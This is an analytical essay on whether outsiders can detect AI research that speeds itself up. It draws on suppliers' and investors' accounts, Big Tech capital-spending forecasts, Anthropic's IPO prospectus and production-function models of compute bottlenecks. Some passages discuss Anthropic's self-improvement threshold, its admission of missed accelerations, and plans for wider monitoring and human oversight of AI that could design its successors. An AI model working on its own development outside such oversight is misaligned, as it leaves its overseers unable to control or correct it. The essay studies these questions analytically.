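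Cohen and Frazzini attribute the delay to investors' limited attention. It was longer when few mutual funds owned both companies, as one would expect if fund managers mainly follow news about shares they hold. Lior Menzly and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010) found a similar pattern between whole industries that buy from each other, and it was weaker where more analysts covered the shares. Usman Ali and David Hirshleifer (2020) found that the returns of companies covered by the same analysts also predict one another, and that the customer effect disappears after allowing for this. That supports the idea that news travels slowly between related companies, but suggests the supply contract itself isn't special.

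The delay is probably shorter now. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published patterns in share returns and found that profits were 58 per cent lower after publication, presumably in part because investors had read the papers. Oracle also has far more analysts than Coastcast had. Slow reading doesn't fully explain the jump in Oracle's share price in September, because investors learned that day of a much larger backlog and a forecast that annual cloud infrastructure revenue would grow from $18 billion to $144 billion in four years. Even so, part of the information had been public since July. An outsider who watches a supplier's share price for signs of a lab's orders may therefore learn of them later than one who reads the announcements.

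### A lab's finances in its investors' accounts

Several of the companies that sell compute to labs also own shares in them, and some must report the effect on their own profits. Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, which means it includes its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. An outsider who knows the size of the stake can therefore estimate the whole loss:

OpenAI's loss = Microsoft's share of the loss ÷ Microsoft's stake

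Microsoft reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September, or roughly $4 billion before tax. The after-tax reduction a year earlier was $523 million. Microsoft's stake was about 32.5 per cent, excluding the latest funding rounds, before OpenAI reorganised itself that month, and about 27 per cent afterwards. Dividing $4 billion by 0.325 gives a quarterly loss for OpenAI of about $12 billion, while dividing by 0.27 gives nearly $15 billion. Some press reports divided the after-tax figure by 27 per cent and got $11.5 billion.

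OpenAI's quarterly loss, as estimated from Microsoft's accounts, doesn't measure its research spending. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified in June 2026, show an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. The operating loss averages $5.2 billion a quarter, well under half of that estimate. capefearadvisors attributes most of the $39.5 billion gap between the two annual losses to the kind of charge on convertible securities that Anthropic booked in 2026. A lab can therefore report a larger loss because investors have become more optimistic and raised its valuation.

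The estimate still had some value, since it showed more than seven months before the leak that OpenAI's losses had become very large. But Microsoft's next report showed a gain of $7.6 billion instead of a loss, because the reorganisation had changed the value of its holding. To an analyst following that line each quarter, OpenAI would have appeared to become profitable.

Microsoft's contracted sales are easier to interpret. In January 2026 it said that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its $625 billion in remaining commercial obligations, or roughly $281 billion. This mostly confirmed what was already known, since OpenAI had announced a $250 billion commitment three months earlier. The leaked accounts show that about half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which includes that money in its total cloud revenue and doesn't report it separately.

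Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, own shares in Anthropic and book gains when its value rises. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, mainly on Anthropic. Alphabet reported a gain of about $8 billion on a private company's shares in the first quarter of 2025 without naming the company, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. When shares have no market price, accounting rules generally let the owner keep the old value until similar shares sell at a different price. Anthropic had completed a funding round at a $61.5 billion valuation in March 2025, before Alphabet reported its results in late April. Outsiders therefore learn very little from such gains that they couldn't already learn from the funding round.

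### Chip makers see many buyers at once

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips and knows a good deal about how much hardware the labs want, but its accounts show less. In the quarter to July 2025, one unnamed customer accounted for 23 per cent of its $46.7 billion revenue (about $10.7 billion) and another for 16 per cent (about $7.5 billion). These were direct customers, a group that includes companies that build servers or distribute chips. If OpenAI rents machines from Oracle, and Oracle buys them from a server maker, Nvidia's sales figures may not list either company, even as "Customer A".

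Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's research speeds up and it asks a cloud company for an extra $5 billion of Nvidia chips, delivered evenly over a year. That would add $1.25 billion to Nvidia's revenue each quarter, or 2.7 per cent of its quarterly revenue in mid-2025. Nvidia gives its revenue forecasts a margin of 2 per cent either way, so the extra order would barely stand out from ordinary forecasting error even if nothing else changed. Nvidia's revenue has grown a great deal since then, so the same order would now be a smaller share of it.

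Chip makers also publish figures about future sales. In October 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company could see $500 billion of sales of its current and next generations of chips through 2026. In December Broadcom's Hock Tan reported $73 billion of AI orders for delivery over 18 months. He told analysts not to treat the figure as a forecast, since he expected more orders to arrive in the meantime. Both figures cover many buyers. When an analyst asked Tan in September 2025 to break down Broadcom's $110 billion order backlog, he would say only that at least half was semiconductors.

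Nvidia must also order ahead from its own suppliers, and it owed them $50.3 billion for future supply at the end of October 2025. Such a costly commitment is decent evidence that Nvidia believed its customers' plans, but it is third-hand evidence about research, because Nvidia was forecasting what cloud companies would buy, and the cloud companies were forecasting what labs would rent. Even suppliers in close contact with a buyer can misjudge the timing. Tan told analysts that customers sometimes reach production unexpectedly and sometimes get delayed, and he refused to predict when his other prospects would place orders.

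TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures chips for Nvidia, Google and many others. In January 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was nervous about spending $52 billion to $56 billion on factories that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. He had spent months talking to customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. They convinced him that AI was helping their businesses, and he also checked that they could afford to pay.

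Wei's checks are good evidence that demand was real, since a mistake would cost TSMC tens of billions of dollars. But they covered cloud companies' sales and finances, and TSMC makes the same chip whether a lab will use it to run experiments or a bank will use it to answer customers. Chip makers' totals would probably rise if research sped up at every large lab at once and all of them bought more hardware, but greater use of AI in offices would raise them just as much.

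### Capital-spending forecasts from the largest buyers

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which at the largest technology companies are now mostly chips and data centres. These companies tell investors each quarter roughly how much they plan to spend. The table gives their forecasts from early 2026, some of which they have since revised.

| Company | Spending in 2025 | Forecast for 2026, January or February | Forecast in April |
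|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about $91 billion | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion |
| Amazon | about $130 billion | about $200 billion | about $200 billion |
| Meta | about $72 billion | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $88 billion (year to June 2025) | no full-year figure | about $190 billion (year to June 2027) |

Companies publish these forecasts early, often before they have built anything, but higher spending doesn't always mean more compute. Meta attributed its $10 billion increase in April mainly to higher component prices, so it was largely planning to pay more for the hardware it already wanted. The increase was therefore weak evidence of growing confidence in its research.

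In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a podcast that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow would be worse if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, came early. On Meta's earnings call the next month, he said it was right to build capacity early so that the company would be ready for the most optimistic cases. He said that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra compute in its advertising and social media business, and at worst would pause building until it needed more capacity. Meta's shares fell about 11 per cent the day after the call.

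The spending Zuckerberg described was a form of insurance. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so it could survive buying too much, whereas Amodei held back for fear of bankrupting Anthropic. Two managers who expect the same progress may place very different orders if only one has a profitable business to fall back on. Ranking companies' confidence in their research by how much they spend is therefore risky.

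Meta's spending also grew when its research was going badly. It released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 to widespread disappointment, and on April 30 it raised its spending forecast for the year from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. A lab that has fallen behind may buy more hardware to catch up. If so, a struggling lab would be about as likely to raise its forecast as one with a secret breakthrough.

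Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score how deeply 510 large US companies had built AI into their business, based on their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. They found no significant link between that score and capital expenditure as a share of revenue. The surge in spending came from fewer than half a dozen technology companies over two years. Most companies rent AI as a service, which doesn't count as capital expenditure, so the result can't show how a lab would behave. But it shows that a company can use AI heavily without visibly changing this figure, and that the total for the sector depends on the plans of a few boards of directors.

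Those few companies are also the hardest to interpret, because each uses its data centres for several businesses. Alphabet uses its chips to train Google DeepMind's Gemini models, answer searches and serve cloud customers, including Anthropic. It reports much of its shared AI research under a heading that also includes general corporate costs. Its spending forecast could rise because Gemini researchers need to run more experiments, or because Anthropic has ordered more TPUs, which would be evidence about a competing lab.

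Executives occasionally reveal part of how their company divides its chips between customers and internal use. In January 2026, investors were disappointed that Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had grown 39 per cent. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, replied that growth would have exceeded 40 per cent if Azure had received all the AI chips that came into use over the previous two quarters. Some had gone to Microsoft's own products and researchers, but she didn't say how many the researchers got.

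## What did Anthropic's own stock-market filing reveal?

Suppliers' accounts can show that a lab ordered chips, but only the lab knows how its researchers used them. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors how fast its managers expected research to move and disclosed enough about its costs for outsiders to estimate how much compute research was using. The company filed the document on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November, making stronger statements about research with each amendment.

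### The warning about accelerated research

The October version contained 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) highlighted copyright disputes, AI-specific taxes and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also cautioned that using AI to build more capable AI could be dangerous if it sharply sped up progress, but nearly any lab could have written that warning.

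The amendment of 2 November was much more specific. Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It also admitted that it had previously failed to recognise a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards, and that this could happen again. Сизов (2026) identifies both statements as new in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ*, which retells TechCrunch's report for Ukrainian readers.

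The definition comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's plan for managing the dangers of more capable models. ENTER.CO's *Anthropic* gives the threshold as twice the baseline pace of improvement, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase. For example, if Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on an invented scale, they would have to gain 20 a year to meet the threshold, and a lab that got there only by buying more chips wouldn't qualify. Anthropic's spending on compute nearly quadrupled in a year, so even its own staff must find it hard to separate the effect of research agents from that of hardware.

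Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI self-improvement threshold covers both anticipated and observed acceleration. Anthropic can therefore meet it before any model has doubled the pace. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that on 2 November the company hadn't found that any current model had crossed the threshold, though it was still evaluating the data.

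### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Eight days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen from current models. Yet on 9 November, in the system card (safety report) for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model, while the amendment concerns where the company expects its research to go.

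Anthropic's view of what it had observed seems to have changed little that autumn. In a September system card, it reported no sustained doubling of its pace, and in November it still credited no released model with one. Its forecast had changed, or at least its willingness to publish it.

Outsiders can work out roughly which models the forecast depends on. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the company tested the new model for longer than its predecessors, so managers must have known it well by 2 November. If they still thought no existing model had crossed the threshold, they were expecting the acceleration from models after Mythos 5.2, about which outsiders know almost nothing.

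The change in wording over eight days may reflect new results, or only the time needed to reach a formal decision. Under the policy, the decision means Anthropic must explore ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to reach unprecedented levels of safety, and keep full oversight of its internal activities, according to ENTER.CO, citing Gizmodo. Playtech lists the consequences as wider monitoring of what the models do, more secure infrastructure and more testing for weaknesses. UA.News says Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. The company may amend its policy to keep people in control.

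### What the accounts show about compute

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $1,163 million in the first half of 2025 and $16,286 million in the first half of 2026. The table lists these figures alongside the company's spending on compute, but only some of its numbers come from Anthropic.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Origin of the figure |
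|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Anthropic |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers | about $1.0 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic for 2026; 2025 worked back from the 2.3-fold growth |
| Everything else, including free access | about $1.3 billion | $6.57 billion | Subtraction |
| Training, research and internal use alone | no estimate | at least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
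| Revenue per dollar of all compute | $0.50 | $1.82 | Division |
| Revenue per dollar spent on serving paying customers | about $1.10 | $6.84 | Division |

In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s S-1 Draws Reactions* (2026), Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, gives a gross margin of 85.4 per cent, with some caveats. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. His independent reading of the accounts is consistent with the serving cost of $2.38 billion, which is 14.6 per cent of the $16.29 billion in revenue.

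The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from about 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 27 per cent a year later. Total spending rose by $6.62 billion, but only about a fifth of the increase went to serving those customers. The rest went mainly to training, research and internal use, while customers were complaining about usage limits.

Anthropic presumably expected research to earn more eventually than serving customers with the same chips. A lab would make that choice if its agents had made research more productive, but also if it feared falling behind its rivals and was training ever larger models to keep up. Each customer also took less computing power to serve than before, which freed capacity for other work. The shift is decent evidence that Anthropic valued research highly, but much weaker evidence that AI was speeding up that research.

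No supplier's accounts could have shown this shift, because Anthropic made it within its own pool of chips. But the company published the half-year figures 118 days after the half-year ended, so the results of a decision made in early January would have taken almost ten months to appear. As a listed company, it will have to keep reporting the cost of providing its service, but it may not have to report its total spending on compute, which outsiders would need to repeat the calculation.

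Revenue per dollar of compute was also an unreliable guide to research progress. It was $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts third-quarter spending on infrastructure and compute at $10 billion, more than in the whole first half, so revenue per dollar fell to about $1.70. Half of the $10 billion went on the expensive short-term capacity behind that quarter's operating loss. Anyone who took the second-quarter figure as evidence of a research breakthrough would also have to conclude that Anthropic's research got worse in the third quarter.

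Price changes can distort Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute in either direction. Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides Management said in October that chip rental prices had surged across the market while AI companies were charging customers less. Some of Anthropic's revenue may also come from distillation, in which another developer trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic hasn't published how much it earns from this practice and is trying to limit it. If it succeeds, the ratio could fall for reasons unrelated to its research.

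The accounts also weaken the case for linking research to fundraising. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, by the end of June 2026, Anthropic had used up only $9.4 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised since 2021. Customers' payments had covered most of its costs, including research. If a lab can pay for a fivefold rise in research and other internal compute largely from sales, the rise needn't lead to a funding round.

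### What outsiders knew already

Anthropic had published much of its research news before it filed the prospectus. In its June essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic wrote that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. It also wrote that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months, rather than every seven as before, and warned that AI able to develop its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that the company wanted labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in that case. In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development.

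Some figures in the essay and the prospectus can't be compared. Anthropic's figure for code per engineer rose from eight times in June to 45 times in the autumn, but the two figures use different periods and baselines. The June figure compares a quarter's output with the average of several years, while the later one compares a day's output with 2024 alone. The rise therefore can't show how much faster engineers became in between.

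An attentive reader already knew in October that Anthropic expected AI to speed up its research. In the amendments, the company added that it thought this was imminent, then that it had formally met its own threshold, and that it had missed earlier accelerations while they were happening. Perhaps the determination would have come out anyway, because the company's policy provides for regular risk reports, with rules on outside review and redaction. The listing probably brought the statement forward by weeks or a few months. It made a much bigger difference to the disclosure of the compute accounts, which Anthropic could have kept secret indefinitely as a private company.

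The timing of the new wording does not reliably show when managers changed their minds. National Law Review explains that the June accounts would have become too old to use on 13 November, so Anthropic had to amend the prospectus to list after that date. Its lawyers could add the research warning to a document they were already revising. SEC staff may also have asked for more detail, and their letters may show whether they did once the SEC releases them.

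Anthropic's admission about past accelerations shows that its managers didn't always know how fast their own research was moving. In those cases, the delay between internal progress and public evidence of it began before anyone at the company had anything to disclose.

### Why companies write down what could go wrong

SEC rules require a company selling shares to describe the important factors that make the investment risky. The company also has a strong reason to be thorough, because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a prospectus contained an untrue statement of an important fact or omitted one that readers needed to avoid being misled. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they checked the document carefully, but the company can't.

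Suppose a shareholder bought Anthropic's shares at the offer price of $83 and sold them at $60 after bad news that the company should have disclosed. The shareholder could claim up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. For 100 million shares, the claims could total as much as $2.3 billion.

A warning in the prospectus is the easiest protection against such a claim. In 1995 Congress shielded many company forecasts from lawsuits, but it excluded forecasts made in a first sale of shares to the public. A company going public depends instead on judges, who often dismiss complaints about a forecast if the company printed specific warnings beside it. Shareholders rarely sue over a listed risk that never materialised. Lawyers therefore list nearly every risk, so readers learn very little about the company from a vague warning.

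The law also explains why Anthropic admitted that it had missed accelerations in the past. The federal appeals court that covers California has allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing misuse or exposure of users' data as something that might happen, when it already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal in 2024 but dismissed it without a ruling. If Anthropic's managers knew that the company had already overlooked an acceleration, mentioning this only as a possibility would have risked a similar lawsuit. The admission is probably one of the more reliable sentences in the document, because it makes the managers look less in control of their research.

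"May imminently meet" is an opinion about the future, and the law is more lenient toward opinions than toward statements of fact. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts about the opinion's basis makes the statement misleading to a reasonable investor. Anthropic cited its internal estimates, so it could be liable if those estimates don't exist or don't support what it said, and a court could order it to produce them.

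### Does the warning also sell shares?

A sceptic can fairly say that an AI company warning of technology that improves itself at double speed is also describing the product its investors hope for, whereas an oil company doesn't attract buyers by warning that its wells might leak. Inc. Russia suggests that such warnings may partly serve as marketing, though it adds that Claude's gains in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity this year are real. ENTER.CO cites TechCrunch's observation that enthusiasts and critics can read the same sentence in opposite ways.

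The prospectus gives the sceptic some support. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic presents "closing the loop" as its core business plan and claims that it will lose to rivals if it fails. So the company describes closing the loop as a goal in one part of the document and as a hazard in another.

Lying to investors is expensive, so managers probably believe their estimates. But the estimates could still be wrong, and the Omnicare ruling protects honest mistakes. Anthropic also chose the threshold, baseline and measurement method, which gave it considerable room to reach either answer in good faith.

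Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab whose managers expect a doubling has a 60 per cent chance of putting such a sentence in its prospectus, and a lab whose managers don't has a 5 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 12, so reading the sentence would raise an observer's estimate that the managers expect a doubling from, say, 20 per cent to 75 per cent. If managers who expect a doubling are right half the time, and one never happens when managers don't expect it, the chance of an actual doubling rises from 10 per cent to about 38 per cent. That is still a much larger shift than a huge chip contract would justify.

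Some details count against the idea that Anthropic was mainly advertising. thezvi complains that the company played down the danger and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible. According to Playtech, the founders acknowledged in a letter to investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of AI's abilities, especially when AI itself is driving that growth. That was unlikely to appeal to investors who wanted the fastest possible growth. But thezvi also notes that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, so the founders weren't promising to give up much.

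The statement could have been more convincing if the safety measures had forced the company to stop work, because the company would have had more to lose by making it. So far the measures don't appear to have slowed it much. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, the day before announcing that it had met the threshold. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of research product management, told reporters that the company had responded to calls for a slower pace with longer testing, and that "Pacing is not like pausing." The statement may hurt the company more through politics. Hindustan Times expects the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections to strengthen support for AI safety laws, and a lab's claim that it is accelerating gives politicians a reason to act.

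Outside measurements are a better test than the company's motives. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported on 24 November that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had found Anthropic's models improving on certain tasks about twice as fast this year as in previous years. METR estimated that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without the other causes would be about 1.8. That is close to Anthropic's threshold, although the company says no released model has crossed it.

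METR's result covers only some tasks, and its estimate of the cause is tentative. It also came 22 days after Anthropic's first warning to investors and five days after trading began, so investors couldn't use it to check the company's claim before buying shares in the listing. But it concerns models that already exist. Anthropic has been late to notice accelerations before, so METR may have measured one that the company hasn't yet recognised in its own results.

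## Would AI research that speeds itself up on fixed hardware change purchases at all?

METR's measurements may mean that Anthropic's research is already accelerating, but a lab could go through much of a software-only loop without signing an extra contract. Its purchases would change only if the loop made managers want more compute and they could get it. Even then, an order would give outsiders early evidence of the loop only if they saw it before most of the progress had happened.

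### Would the lab want more compute?

Economists use a production function to describe how much a company gets out of what it puts in. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a common one to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace at which software improves, K is the compute available for experiments and L is AI research labour. The weight α, which Forethought sets at 0.5, measures the importance of compute. ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace compute. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. Below zero, research needs both, as a bakery needs both bakers and ovens, and adding more of only one soon stops helping.

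Suppose a lab starts with one unit each of labour and compute, so that Y = 1, and its agents then improve until they supply 100 units of labour with the same compute. If ρ is −0.2, the bracket comes to 0.699 and research runs 6.0 times as fast. If ρ is 0.2, the bracket comes to 1.756 and research runs 16.7 times as fast.

How much the lab wants another chip depends on the marginal product of compute, which is the extra progress that one more unit would bring:

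marginal product of compute = αK^(ρ − 1)Y^(1 − ρ)

It starts at 0.5 in both cases. At ρ = −0.2 it rises 8.6-fold, to 0.5 × 6.0^1.2, or about 4.3. At ρ = 0.2 it rises 9.5-fold, to 0.5 × 16.7^0.8, or about 4.75. The table gives results for other values of ρ.

| ρ | Pace with 100 units of labour | Fastest possible pace | Rise in compute's marginal product | Compute's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
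| −1 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.9-fold | 0.99 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | about 6 | 6.8-fold | 0.86 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 | 8.6-fold | 0.72 |
| 0 | 10 | no limit | 10-fold | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 16.7 | no limit | 9.5-fold | 0.28 |
| 1 | 50.5 | no limit | none | 0.01 |

An extra chip becomes more useful unless labour and compute are perfect substitutes. The amount of compute a lab wants can also become unrealistically large, because the marginal product of compute depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If chips cost the same and the lab valued each unit of progress as much as before, it would keep buying until it had 100 units of compute to match its 100 units of labour. No lab could pay for that much compute or find anyone to supply it, so cash and supply would set the size of the order, as they probably do already.

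Compute's share of output, in the last column, is αK^ρ divided by the bracket. It starts at 0.50 and rises to about 0.72 at ρ = −0.2, but falls to about 0.28 at ρ = 0.2. At a share of 0.72, 1 per cent more compute speeds up research by 0.72 per cent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that a lab which spends its research budget efficiently will spend the same share of it on compute. That split would therefore be good evidence about ρ, but labs don't publish it.

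When ρ is negative, compute limits how fast research can go, however much labour the lab adds. At ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5, the maximum is 32 times the starting pace. This maximum rises in proportion to K, so a lab with twice the compute could reach 64 times that pace.

AI labour also needs hardware, since agents run on chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calculates the number of agents by multiplying the compute that runs them by the efficiency of the software, then dividing by the compute each agent needs. Take a lab that uses half its research chips for experiments and half for agents, and suppose better software lets each chip do 100 times as much agent work. At ρ = −0.2, the lab does best to raise the share of chips used for experiments to 68 per cent. At ρ = 0.2, it should cut that share to 24 per cent and run more agents. Each chip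 then yields 6.5 times as much research in the first case and 19 times as much in the second, so the lab has good reason to want more chips in both. But outsiders can't see the lab change how it divides its own chips.

A shortage of human labor could remove the incentive to buy more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, some of which only humans can do. Better AI helps by producing more research per chip and by shrinking the human-only share. If that share shrinks slowly, human work limits progress, and buying more agents or chips achieves little. The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a lab would run short of people or compute first.

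### How easily can AI labour replace experiments?

Most evidence on ρ comes from ordinary industries. Forethought gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economists' estimates, which implies that software progress could reach a maximum of between 2 and 100 times today's speed. One estimate for American factories is about −0.4. If that held for AI research, software progress could speed up no more than about sixfold, however many highly capable agents worked on it.

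Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the figure for AI labs directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

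The first estimate of σ was 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. Labs bought much more compute per employee as it got cheaper, as a company would if one input could easily replace the other. The second estimate was based on the number of experiments close in size to the lab's largest model. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, yet labs didn't replace them with researchers. The resulting σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

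The data are weak evidence. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was one third of training compute at every lab in every year, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. They measure the number of large experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so that number is the same throughout their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, but point out that the two results should have agreed if the simpler method were right.

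Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, thinks compute would hold back a loop only in its later stages. Economists' estimates of how well labour can replace capital usually come from workplaces where the ratio of the two varies about twofold, whereas a loop would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a lab with fixed chips can run more experiments.

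An opponent could reply that only the large experiments matter and that more efficient software doesn't increase their number, since labs use the compute they save to train bigger models. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so that supply now allows fewer large experiments, but software progress hasn't slowed.

He puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a maximum speed-up of less than 10 times implausible. He argues that where ρ falls in that range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems a bit high. With 1,000 times the labour, research runs about 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0, and a threefold difference could decide whether the same progress takes a lab four months or a year.

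Compute could also be scarce in training rather than in experiments, because some software improvements work only in very large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which helps a lot when training compute is high and relatively little when it is low. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case where capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of training compute and algorithms of quality 10, capability is 100. If agents raise the quality of the algorithms to 1,000, capability stays at 100 unless the company adds hardware.

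A lab whose improvements worked best in large models would badly want more chips. But past improvements may have favoured large models only because labs kept building larger ones and had no reason to look for other kinds. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive and the evidence for it shaky.

Past data can't easily settle the question, because compute and software improved together. The cleanest test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but admit it's expensive. As alternatives, they suggest using AI agents instead of people, or asking managers how much more they'd achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

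Researchers have begun testing this question with agents. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment that gives an agent a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, which researchers can vary while keeping everything else the same. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on more powerful Nvidia chips with a matching budget, and its average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent was limited by its poor experimental design, which shows that extra hardware can be useless to a weak researcher. But a lab whose AI research speeds itself up would by definition have strong researchers.

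Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close labs are to a self-sustaining loop. By their rough calculation, the loop requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude after a gain of 16 points, which is 9 per cent a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues add that the effect of each point has been growing. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

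How much outsiders can learn from purchases depends on how strongly compute limits research. If ρ is well below zero, the loop stalls early and a lab has to buy hardware to go faster, so its orders would probably follow its research. But such a loop would also be slow and fairly undramatic. If ρ is close to zero or above it, a lab can make a lot of progress on the chips it has, and outsiders would learn the least from its purchases when they most needed evidence of that progress.

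### Why purchases might not move

A lab can first move chips away from serving customers, but this frees only a limited amount of compute. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent 27 per cent of its compute budget on serving paying customers. Turning them all away would have given it only a little over a third more compute for everything else, and no sales to pay for it. A small shift is therefore much more plausible than a large one.

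AI research that speeds itself up can also take chips from other research, which seems to have happened at OpenAI. Willison reproduced a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and July and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. With 3,000 researchers, an invented figure, $600 a day each comes to about $660 million a year. That is around 2 per cent of OpenAI's total costs in 2025, and a company can easily meet an increase that small with chips it already has. The estimate is too low if a few researchers spend far more than the rest.

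OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on such agents is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

Managers may also have already ordered enough hardware a year or more in advance. Research that speeds itself up reduces the need for hardware, because software that makes agents cheaper to run usually makes customers cheaper to serve. If serving costs had fallen by 90% and customer usage had stayed the same, Anthropic could have freed almost a quarter of its compute budget. But customers have tended to use more AI as it improved, so the saving may not last.

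A lab that wants more chips may lack the money or be held back by supply. If its agents have only just improved, it may not have earned anything from them yet. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding better algorithms, from the broad ones that customers pay for. Narrow abilities could accelerate on their own, and then sales would give the lab no extra money for chips. Supply can also be limited by local opposition, which ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

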